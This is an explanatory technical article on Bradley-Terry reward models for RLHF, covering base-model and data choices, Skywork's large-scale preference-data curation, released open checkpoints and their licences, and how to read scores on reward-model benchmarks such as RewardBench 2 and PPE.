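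When NVIDIA trained reward models from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the RewardBench score rose from 92.0 at 7B to 95.2 at 72B, and the style of a response influenced the larger models less relative to its quality. Newer starting models were not always better. Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length before answering, scored 91.7 with reasoning turned off, compared with 93.2 for Qwen2.5-14B. With reasoning turned on, it scored 46.4, worse than guessing between two responses. NVIDIA suspected a mismatch between its preference data and the reasoning mode, so the 46.4 probably reflects the format more than the model's ability.

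When Ahrabian and colleagues began their work, more than half of the top 30 models on the RewardBench leaderboard started from Llama 3. They searched 40 candidates and found alternatives of similar size that scored 3 to 14 percent higher, most consistently from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The search took about 4,500 GPU-hours, even with a small dataset, so they also looked for a way to choose a starting model with less compute. Many standard language model benchmarks correlated strongly with the final reward model score (0.8 or above) but were poor at identifying the few best starting models. A formula that combined four benchmark scores with the number of parameters did better.

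### Data mixes and repeated passes

Malik and colleagues trained on two collections of preference pairs, separately and together. One was the Tulu mix labelled by GPT-4o. The other was the Skywork mix, 80,000 pairs that Skywork AI had selected from existing datasets for an earlier series of reward models. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model, the results were:

| Training data | Average | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
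|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 69.4 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.7 |
| Skywork mix | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 90.7 | 89.6 |

The Tulu mix was better for spotting factual errors, and the Skywork mix was better for safety and for focus, which means noticing when a response has drifted from the question. Combining the two scored slightly below the better single mix in each domain shown, but it produced the best average for every starting model on which Malik and colleagues tried all three options. Some of the gain may come from the amount of data, since the combined set has about 350,000 pairs and they found that training on only part of either mix lowered the scores.

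As a control, reward models were trained on the Tulu mix with labels reversed. One scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from random guessing, because it had learned to prefer the worse responses.

The usual advice is to train for one epoch, since a network that sees the same pairs repeatedly may start to memorise them. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help. With the fine-tuned Tulu 8B model, the Tulu mix and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the average score was 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the score fell with each additional epoch, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. With Qwen as the starting model, the second epoch added 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

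NVIDIA also tried longer training but got its best results from one epoch. Its model was about nine times as large and was trained on different data, so the two findings don't conflict. They suggest that developers should tune the number of epochs together with the learning rate instead of fixing it at one.

### Curating 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues put most of their effort into the labels. They gathered about 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or responses written by language models, and set out to separate the good labels from the bad. They started from the 80,000 pairs of the Skywork mix and then worked as follows:

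1. Language models write notes on each pair. The notes cover the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Human annotators use the notes to label a small sample. They must look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they make the final judgment themselves. The team calls these gold labels.
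3. The team trains a reward model and tests it on the gold pairs. For each pair that the model gets wrong, a search finds the eight most similar pairs among those still unchecked. For pairs that it gets right, the number depends on its confidence: four if it gave the right response a 60 percent chance of winning, and one if it gave it 90 percent.
4. Several language models label the pairs that the search found. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs with the human labels as examples. Each model votes several times, and the team combines the votes into what it calls silver labels, which train the next reward model.
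5. After eight rounds, which yield about a million pairs, automatic filtering takes over. The best reward model so far checks the remaining pairs, and language models relabel those where it disagrees with the original label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provides another check.

The search focuses on the reward model's mistakes. For instance, if the model keeps giving the higher score to a fluent but wrong answer to a chemistry question, the next round will include more pairs like that one.

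The filtering left 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced the human labels over about nine months, together completing 2,000 to 3,000 a week at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. That pace implies roughly 100,000 human labels, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

The team then tested which parts of the procedure mattered, using average scores across several reward model benchmarks. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model trained on the starting data. Two smaller experiments covered only the first round. In one, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. The other compared ways of labelling by hand, against a starting score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had the notes, and to 74.2 when they followed the full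 protocol, which included search engines and language models.

Before the labelling experiment, the team checked that its three sets of pairs were about equally useful and found differences of up to 0.6 points. Chance could therefore explain the gain from plain human labelling, but not the gain from the full protocol. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving people time, tools and a clear standard. The annotators could also consult most of the leading language models of the time, so the "human" labels involved a lot of machine help.

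The 0.1 figure may also understate how much AI-only curation can help in general. In a longer experiment, eight rounds of filtering by language models and a reward model, with no human examples in the prompts, raised the score from 72.2 with unfiltered data to 74.2. With human examples to guide the filtering, it reached 79.0. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test fully automatic labelling with the best reasoning models available at the time.

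They also measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels. On questions with a fairly objective answer, language models alone matched 75 percent of the labels, people without AI tools matched 81 percent, and language models with retrieved human examples matched 93 percent. This comparison somewhat favours the team's own method, because annotators used language models and the same guidelines to produce the gold labels.

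**Public datasets compared.** In the same paper, the team trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them pooled. The pooled model averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, and the best single dataset, a mix made for the small OLMo 2 language model, averaged 69.4. That gap is within the range of chance, so pooling gave no clear gain despite adding much more data. Many of the datasets are mixtures of the others, so pooling adds repetition as well as variety, along with labels that contradict one another.

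This is consistent with the benefit that Malik and colleagues found from combining the Tulu and Skywork mixes, since those two had different strengths and the pairs in each had already been selected. The average also hides differences between datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from users of a chatbot comparison site averaged only 61.7, yet it had the highest score on the benchmark built from such votes.

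The final 8B reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, a 70B model. A panel of all the language models used for labelling scored 86.0 when it judged the benchmark pairs directly, so the reward model does about as well as its AI labellers at a small fraction of the cost.

All the ablation results are in benchmark points, so they don't show how much each step would improve a policy trained with the reward model. Skywork AI released the models but not the 26 million pairs, so outside researchers can't repeat the ablations. The paper reports that the 8B model agreed with human judgments 81 percent of the time on an internal test set, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

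### Changing the loss instead

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry loss throughout, partly because they saw little evidence that alternatives were better. They compared reward models that different teams had built from Gemma-2-27B, a Google language model. Skywork's earlier model, which used the plain loss, averaged 71.2 on the seven benchmarks. LDL-Reward, which learns a distribution of scores, averaged 71.0, and QRM, which uses quantile regression, averaged 65.0.

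The team acknowledges that the finding applies only to this series of models. A gap of 0.2 points is no evidence against LDL-Reward, and the 6-point gap for QRM may have causes other than the loss, since each team chose its own training settings. The order differs among the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B in the same results. QRM scored 69.5 and URM, which also estimates its own uncertainty, scored 69.9. Both scores fall between those of Skywork's two models trained with the ordinary loss, which scored 70.1 and 69.1.

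The ranking also depends on the benchmark. The Gemma version of QRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the group, at 76.7, but scored close to chance on three of the other benchmarks. To isolate the effect of the loss, someone would need to start each version from the same model, train it on the same pairs, and put equal effort into tuning.

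## The released checkpoints

By mid-2025 the RewardBench leaderboard listed 166 reward models, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues noted that most were open-weight. Many were built with weights or training data from a much smaller number of releases. The table covers the main releases. "Plain" means that the model outputs a single score and was trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The last column gives the base model's licence, because the licence conditions usually carry over to a reward model built from that base.

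| Checkpoint | Releaser and date | Size | Base model | Training data | Type | Base model's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | OpenBMB, 2023 | 13B | Llama 2 | UltraFeedback and other sets; public | Plain | Llama 2 |
| Starling-RM | UC Berkeley, Nov 2023 | 7B | Llama 2 Chat | Nectar; public | Ranking form of Bradley-Terry | Llama 2 |
| InternLM2-Reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024 | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | InternLM2 | 2.4 million pairs; not public | Modified Bradley-Terry | InternLM2 |
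| Eurus-RM | OpenBMB, 2024 | 7B | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback and two related sets; public | Modified Bradley-Terry | Apache 2.0 |
| ArmoRM | RLHFlow, 2024 | 8B | Llama 3 | Preference 700K; public | Multi-attribute | Llama 3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | NVIDIA, June 2024 | 340B | Nemotron-4 Base | HelpSteer2; public | Multi-attribute | NVIDIA Open Model |
| Skywork-Reward v0.1, v0.2 | Skywork AI, Sept and Oct 2024 | 8B, 27B | Llama 3.1 Instruct, Gemma 2 | Skywork mix; public | Plain | Llama 3.1, Gemma |
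| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA, Oct 2024 | 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | HelpSteer2 with added preferences; public | Bradley-Terry plus regression | Llama 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Allen Institute for AI, Nov 2024 | 8B | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 mix; public | Plain | Llama 3.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech, late 2024 | 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Skywork mix with strength labels; public | Weighted Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 |
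| WorldPM | Alibaba's Qwen team, May 2025 | 72B | Qwen2.5 | 15 million forum pairs; not public | Plain | Qwen |
| RewardBench 2 models | Allen Institute for AI, June 2025 | 8B, 70B | Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 and Skywork mixes; public | Plain | Llama 3.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork AI, July 2025 | 0.6B to 8B | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct, Qwen3 | 26 million curated pairs; not public | Plain | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Apache 2.0 |

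### What each release added

The two 2023 models learned largely from GPT-4's judgments, so they approximate its preferences at the time. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of several responses to each prompt, and Nectar contains its rankings of seven. Starling's training loss uses whole rankings and reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss when there are only two responses.

InternLM2-Reward was trained on more than 2.4 million human and AI-generated preference pairs, with a focus on English and Chinese. Its developers released three sizes so that researchers could study how reward models change with scale. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate attribute ratings. A small extra network weights each rating based on the prompt, so verbosity could matter more for a quick factual question than for an essay.

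NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has only about 10,000 examples, but people rated each response on five attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a multi-attribute regression model trained on these ratings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) argues that such models are better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. For its 70B model, NVIDIA added direct preferences to the same dataset and combined regression with Bradley-Terry training.

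Skywork AI returned to the plain loss in September 2024 and focused on data selection, which produced the Skywork mix. In October it released version 0.2, after removing 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. INF Tech then had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen response in the cleaned dataset was than the rejected one, so that clear preferences would count more in training.

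The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released one reward model with Tulu 3 and a much larger collection with RewardBench 2. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists 70 checkpoints in seven sets, which were used to develop the benchmark and compare its scores with the models' performance in use. Most users need only one checkpoint, but the collection is unusually valuable to researchers because its models differ in known ways.

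WorldPM tests whether preference models improve with scale, as language models do. The Qwen team trained on preference pairs from public forums, using readers' votes as labels, and offered the resulting model as a starting point for further preference training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that WorldPM found steady gains from scale on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

The curation effort described earlier produced the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models. One is an experimental version of the 8B Llama model, trained on all 40 million pairs. Skywork had discarded about a third of these pairs during curation, but put them back for this version with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. This version scores higher on benchmarks, but Skywork recommends it only for research and other non-production purposes.

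### Which ones people still use

Weights don't change after release, so an old reward model works as long as current software can load it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, reports downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, over the 30 days to 27 July 2026. Skywork's 8B v0.2 model had 77,305 downloads and ArmoRM had 42,101, while InternLM2-Reward 7B had 634, Eurus-RM 437 and INF-ORM 84. INF-ORM's size probably deterred many users, but size doesn't explain the low counts for InternLM2-Reward and Eurus-RM, which are about as small as the two popular models. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since an automated pipeline may download the same file hundreds of times while a company that keeps its own copy counts once. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model has also had about 51,000 downloads in a month.

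Amazon used one of the newer Skywork models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in training a 106-billion-parameter language model from open components. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reward model supplied the reward for the final stage, which covers open-ended quality. Amazon chose a public reward model over an in-house one so that others could reproduce the recipe.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt to different users' preferences. The scalar models it tested included both generations of Skywork, Ai2's Tulu 3 reward model, and URM and GRM, two families from academic groups. UltraRM and WorldPM were among the 27 models in the bias study. NVIDIA still offered its 70B model as a free hosted service in 2026. The general-purpose checkpoints in all these projects date from 2025 or earlier.

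Bradley-Terry reward models from 2026 are often more specialised. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains one on pairs of solutions to the same programming problem, and *CRISP* (2026) trains two small ones, from Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, to judge cultural propriety. Researchers who want a controlled comparison often train their own reward model instead of downloading one. *RRC* (2026), for example, trains both scalar and generative reward models on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 so that differences in data don't affect the comparison.

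### Practical differences

**Compute and memory.** A Bradley-Terry reward model reads the prompt and response in one forward pass, whereas a generative reward model writes its judgment token by token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters, which NVIDIA's 340B model exceeds. A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 70B model needs about nine times as much computation as an 8B model to score the same text. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 1.2 GB for Skywork's smallest model, 16 GB for an 8B model and 140 GB for a 70B model. The 340B model needs 680 GB, more than the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model shares hardware with the policy. Amazon's 8B reward model was small next to its policy, which has 106 billion parameters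 and uses 12 billion of them for each token.

**Context length.** Skywork advises keeping text within the 16,384 tokens that Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* gives a limit of 4,096 tokens for its 70B model, or about 3,000 English words, which a long conversation or a program with its explanation can exceed. Both limits are too short for the longest tasks language models now do. When Chang and colleagues trained a model to search the web, its trajectories were 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and they used a language model to grade the final answers instead.

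**Text format.** A reward model and a policy from the same family usually share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the developer can pass the policy's tokens directly to the reward model. If the families differ, the developer has to convert the policy's output back into text and tokenize it again. This is only a minor inconvenience, and Amazon paired a policy from the GLM family with a reward model from Qwen. Shared lineage may matter more for training results, and Malik and colleagues recommend it for RLHF.

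A reward model's input needs the same conversation format as its training data, whichever tokenizer the model uses. Skywork tells users not to add a system prompt, the block of instructions that often precedes a conversation, and its sample code removes a duplicate start-of-text marker that the software might insert. A formatting mistake usually changes the score without producing an error message.

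Skywork's sample code scores two answers to a word problem in which Jane splits nine apples equally among herself and her two siblings. The correct answer, three apples each, gets 23.0. The wrong answer, which leaves Jane out of the division, gets 3.59. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap implies odds of about 270 million to one that a judge would prefer the correct answer. No set of labels could justify that much confidence, so the scores don't give calibrated probabilities.

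The range also changes with the prompts. Chang and colleagues used the Skywork model to score the responses in three public datasets:

- On votes from a chatbot comparison site, the chosen responses averaged 17.1 and the rejected ones 12.1.
- On HelpSteer3, the averages were 9.6 and 3.0.
- On HH-RLHF, they were −4.2 and −8.4.

As they point out, these figures can't be used to rank the three datasets. The lack of a shared zero also affects their training method, which penalised overlong responses only when the raw score was positive. The arbitrary offset for a prompt could therefore partly determine whether an overlong response was penalised.

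Reward models can score on very different scales. The bias study compared scores for sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average gap for each occupation was 27.0 points with Eurus-RM and 0.002 with ArmoRM, mostly because of the difference in scale. A developer who swaps one reward model for another therefore has to retune anything that depends on the size of the score, including the weight of the KL penalty.

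### Licences and data

Most of the reward models in the table use one of Meta's Llama licences. These allow commercial use with conditions, including a separate agreement for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when that Llama version came out. Four of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models are based on Qwen3 and use the simpler Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification with attribution. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer the 8B Qwen version to the 8B Llama version, regardless of their scores. A reward model's developers can also add their own conditions, so users need to check its licence as well as the base model's.

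HelpSteer2 and the Skywork mix can be downloaded by anyone, but Shanghai AI Laboratory has not released the preference pairs used to train InternLM2-Reward. Most of the datasets behind Skywork-Reward-V2 are public, though outsiders don't know which pairs and corrected labels were used to train it.

### Shared ancestry

In mid-2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. They saw this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024, when the first Skywork models appeared.

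Many of the checkpoints are connected through Skywork's models or data. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B starts from Skywork's 8B reward model, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), and adds a new output layer that estimates uncertainty. INF-ORM and Ai2's 8B model for RewardBench 2 were both trained on Skywork's preference pairs, which Ai2 combined with the Tulu 3 mix. Skywork's data includes pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2.

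Another group of models draws on Preference 700K, a collection that merges eight public sources. The group includes GRM-llama3-8B-distill, whose developers used the collection to train only a new scoring layer, and ArmoRM. The training data for Skywork-Reward-V2 drew on both groups' collections.

The reward models also start from only a few base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models from the September 2025 leaderboard, released by five developers. Six started from a Llama 3 model and four from Gemma 2. Datasets with no pairs in common may still share a labeller. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback and Nectar, and GPT-4o labelled the Tulu 3 mix and INF-ORM's preference strengths.

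The checkpoints' shared ancestry matters when people use one reward model to check another. Suppose two models each pick the better response 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64 percent of pairs and both wrong on 4 percent, so when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time. If the second model copies the first, that figure is still 80 percent, so agreement adds nothing. If it copies the first on a random half of the pairs and its errors are independent on the rest, the figure is 86 percent. The real overlap between any two checkpoints is unknown, but with this much shared ancestry, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

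Related models can still score the same sentences differently. In the bias study, Skywork's 8B v0.2 model gave clearly higher scores to sentences with male pronouns, while INF-ORM, which was trained from a larger Llama model on nearly the same pairs, showed no clear difference by pronoun gender. Such differences show that at least one model's scores depend on something other than the shared data.

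A second reward model provides a more independent check if its base model, data and labellers are different. InternLM2-Reward comes closest among the smaller models in the table, with its own base model and its own collection of preference pairs. But those pairs aren't public, so nobody outside the laboratory can tell how many came from the same sources as the other models' pairs.

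## The benchmarks and how to read a score

For almost every reward model benchmark, the developers choose a set of prompts, attach two or more responses to each one, and record which response is right. The reward model then scores every response, and its ranking accuracy is the share of items on which the right response scores highest. No policy has to generate text during the test, so it is quick to run. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical 8B reward model and 30 minutes for a 70B one.

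Every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset that each prompt adds to the scores doesn't affect the result. Neither does the size of the gap between the two scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two answers about Schrödinger's cat that differ by one word. The correct answer mentions quantum superposition, and the wrong one mentions quantum entanglement. A reward model from the URM family gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which earns full credit.

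### The seven tests

Papers on reward models usually report some of the scores in this table. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) is one project with two separate tests.

| Test | Prompts | Basis for the right answer | Size | Chance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 23 existing sources | How the team built each pair, plus manual checks | 2,985 pairs | 50% | Mean of four categories |
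| RM-Bench | Existing test sets | Human checkers, unit tests and answer keys | 1,327 prompts, 11,943 comparisons | 50% | Mean of four domains |
| PPE Preference | Chatbot Arena users | The vote of the user who asked | 16,038 pairs | 50% | Share of votes matched |
| PPE Correctness | Five existing test sets | Answer keys and programs | 2,555 prompts, about 12,800 pairs | 50% | Mean of five test sets |
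| RMB | Chatbot users, 49 kinds of task | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks | Pairs and longer lists | 50% for pairs, lower for lists | Mean over helpfulness and harmlessness |
| JudgeBench | Hard existing test sets | Answer keys and programs | 620 pairs | 50% | Varies between papers |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished user prompts | Differs by domain | 1,865 prompts | 25% | Mean of six domains |

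*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of these tests. Its four categories are chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In many of its pairs, the way the team made the pair determines which reply is right. For example, some pairs put a working program next to one with a bug, or a refusal next to a harmful reply. Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that the RewardBench team checked its pairs by hand but didn't explain how.

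Liu, Yao and colleagues criticised early benchmarks for often pairing a right response from a strong language model with a wrong one from a weak model, which meant a reward model could score well just by rewarding the strong model's style. For most of their own benchmark, RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses. In the chat domain, it answered a factual question and then inserted errors into its answer, and human annotators confirmed that the original was correct and the errors were real. For code and mathematics, the team sampled many GPT-4o answers and used unit tests and answer keys to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

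RM-Bench has three versions of every response: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with headings and bullet points. Each version of the correct response is compared with each version of the incorrect one, giving nine comparisons per prompt, so researchers can measure how much style affects the scores. Because these nine comparisons share most of their content, the benchmark's 11,943 comparisons carry much less information than the same number of separate questions would. The chat domain has only 129 prompts but makes up a quarter of the final score.

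*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE Preference, a benchmark designed to avoid both artificial errors and AI labels. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 chatbots and more than 121 languages. The accuracy score excludes votes for a tie.

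PPE Correctness uses prompts with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 answers to every prompt. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the answers were right, then drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each remaining prompt. The wrong answers are therefore a model's own mistakes, as they would be during reinforcement learning. Always choosing the longer answer scores 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

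*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of everyday requests, many of which have no answer key. GPT-4 rated each response against principles written for that request, and people checked the results, so a high score partly means agreement with GPT-4. Besides pairs, the benchmark has best-of-n items, where the reward model must pick the best response from a longer list.

JudgeBench uses difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding where one response is verifiably correct. It was designed for language models acting as judges, but it can also be used to evaluate reward models.

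### How RewardBench 2 fixes its answers

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 around prompts that developers had not seen. About 70 percent are unpublished questions that people typed into a chatbot. The responses came from 20 language models or from people. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, and each domain has its own method for deciding which responses are right. The last two columns give the scores of INF-ORM and the 4B Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

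| Domain | Prompts | How the developers chose the right response | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork-V2 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 41.9 | 46.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check | 96.4 | 92.2 |
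| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly different prompt | 90.3 | 96.6 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 86.2 | 67.4 |
| **Mean of the six domains** | | | **76.5** | **75.5** |
| **Mean over all prompts** | | | **81.3** | **82.4** |

The factuality labels are probably the least certain. The developers discarded about 30 percent of the items because the two AI judges disagreed, but an error that both judges made would have stayed in. The developers checked only a sample of the labels.

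Questions in the Ties domain have several right answers, and the domain has its own scoring rule. Suppose the question is to name a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.1 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.9. The model earns credit for accuracy because every right answer outscores the wrong one, but it loses the credit for margins because the gap between blue and brown (0.2) is smaller than the spread among the right answers (0.9). The rule matters for reinforcement learning because a policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from blue to red than by correcting brown to blue.

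### What the averages do

RewardBench 2 gives its 102 Ties prompts the same total weight as its 495 Focus prompts, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. This weighting can change how models rank. INF-ORM leads the small Skywork model by a point on the official average, but would trail it by about a point if every prompt counted equally. The official weighting is reasonable because it keeps large domains from dominating the average, but nobody uses a reward model on exactly that mix. For a developer who needs a reward model for factual questions, the factuality score is more useful than the average.

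JudgeBench scores also depend on how the results are averaged. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report the plain mean of the four category scores (macro averaging). Their percentages are consistent with a set of 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding pairs, so one coding pair changes the average by 0.6 points and one knowledge pair by less than 0.2. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at medium effort scored 81.9 under macro averaging, and Skywork's main 8B model scored 80.0. If every pair counts equally (micro averaging), o3-mini drops to 76.6 and Skywork's model to 78.6, which reverses their order.

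### Four responses instead of two

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because RewardBench 2 has more wrong responses per prompt. Suppose a reward model picks the right response from a pair 90 percent of the time. With three wrong responses, it has to score the right one above each of them, which it would do $0.9^3 = 73$ percent of the time if its errors were independent.

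The errors are correlated because all three comparisons involve the same right response. If the model underrates that response, it will likely get more than one comparison wrong. The formula for independent errors gives a model that guesses a score of $0.5^3 = 12.5$ percent, when the correct figure is 25. Extending the Bradley-Terry model to four responses gives the correct figure. If the right response is favored 9 to 1 over each wrong one, it has a $9/(9+1+1+1) = 75$ percent chance of coming first. The chance is higher if the errors cluster on a few hard prompts. For example, a model that is always right on 80 percent of prompts and guesses on the rest would get 90 percent of pairs and 85 percent of four-way items right.

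INF-ORM scored 95.1 on RewardBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2, a drop of about 19 points. By the extended formula, the same skill would give a score of about 87 on four-way items, so the format alone could account for about 8 points of the drop. Harder questions would account for the rest.

### How much is noise

A benchmark is a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The precise instruction following domain has 160 prompts, so a score near 45 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. URM's 8B model scored 45.0 in this domain and INF-ORM scored 41.9, a difference of five prompts.

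The same calculation for all of RewardBench 2 gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for INF-ORM. Most of that comes from the three smallest domains, which have a quarter of the prompts but half of the weight. Comparisons between two models on identical prompts are somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Even so, the leaderboard order of models within a point of each other means very little. PPE Preference is much larger, and its standard error is about half a point or less.

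### Where the ceiling is

A perfect reward model would score close to 100 on a benchmark with an answer key, but lower on one that uses a single person's vote for each pair, because people disagree. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If 84 percent of people preferred the same response in every pair, two people picked at random would agree 73 percent of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), and a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match 84 percent of individual votes. But agreement would also be 73 percent if people were unanimous on about 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could match more than 73 percent of the votes. From the agreement rate alone, we can conclude only that the highest possible score is between 73 and 84 percent.

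Frick and colleagues do not report how often Chatbot Arena users agree with each other. The best judge in their tests, an ensemble of language models, matched only 68.6 percent of votes, but its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from the votes. Much of the disagreement over single votes averages out, as one would expect if a lot of it is noise. Skywork's main 8B model has since reached 77.3 percent, so the highest achievable score is probably at least that, unless some of the test votes were in its training data.

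### One model across the tests

In the results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues compiled, INF-ORM has seven very different scores:

| RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 |

The model's score of 95.1 on RewardBench means it gets about one pair in twenty wrong, and many of that benchmark's pairs are easy. On PPE Correctness, where both answers come from the same language model and only one is correct, it's wrong more than a third of the time.

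Scores are easier to compare as a share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. INF-ORM covers 90 percent of that gap on RewardBench. Its scores on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are almost the same, but guessing gets about 25 on RewardBench 2 and 50 on RM-Bench. The model therefore covers 69 percent of the gap on RewardBench 2 and 51 percent on RM-Bench. On PPE Preference it covers 28 percent, though a perfect score isn't attainable there. With the judge ensemble's score of 68.6 as the upper limit instead, it covers about three quarters.

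Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the benchmark. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 86.7 on RewardBench, more than 8 points below INF-ORM. On PPE Preference it scored 67.7, 3.5 points above INF-ORM. INF-ORM also scored higher on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while GPT-4o scored higher on RMB and PPE Correctness.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

Two studies seem to conflict on how closely scores on different benchmarks track each other. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on five of these tests and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, which would suggest that any one test could replace the others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 of the top public reward models and found weak correlations. They warn against judging a reward model by any single benchmark, because as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other tests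 could rise, fall or stay about the same.

Much of the difference comes from the range of models. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad controls, which any sensible test will score low. One of them, the model trained on reversed labels, scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and 36.2 on PPE Preference. The other 14 models scored between 49.8 and 72.6 on RewardBench 2, and all were within 4 points of each other on PPE Preference. The correlation between the two tests is 0.89 across all 17 models. Calculated from the published scores, it falls to about 0.46 without the three controls, and to about 0.14 without the next weakest model as well. Both tests give the broken models low scores, but this is little help to someone choosing between good ones.

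The range of models doesn't explain everything, since some tests do agree on good models. Among the same 14, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 still have a correlation of about 0.90. The pattern is similar for the 24 public scalar reward models in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' results that came out before their own. RewardBench has a correlation of about 0.87 with RewardBench 2 but about zero with PPE Preference. Leaving out one version of QRM that did unusually badly on PPE Preference raises the latter correlation only to about 0.17.

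RewardBench and RewardBench 2 both mainly test whether a reward model can spot a flaw that their developers inserted or checked for. Half of RewardBench 2's domains are harder versions of material in earlier tests. Users who voted on Chatbot Arena could prefer an answer for any reason, so a reward model can get better at finding off-topic answers and unsafe replies without predicting these votes any better.

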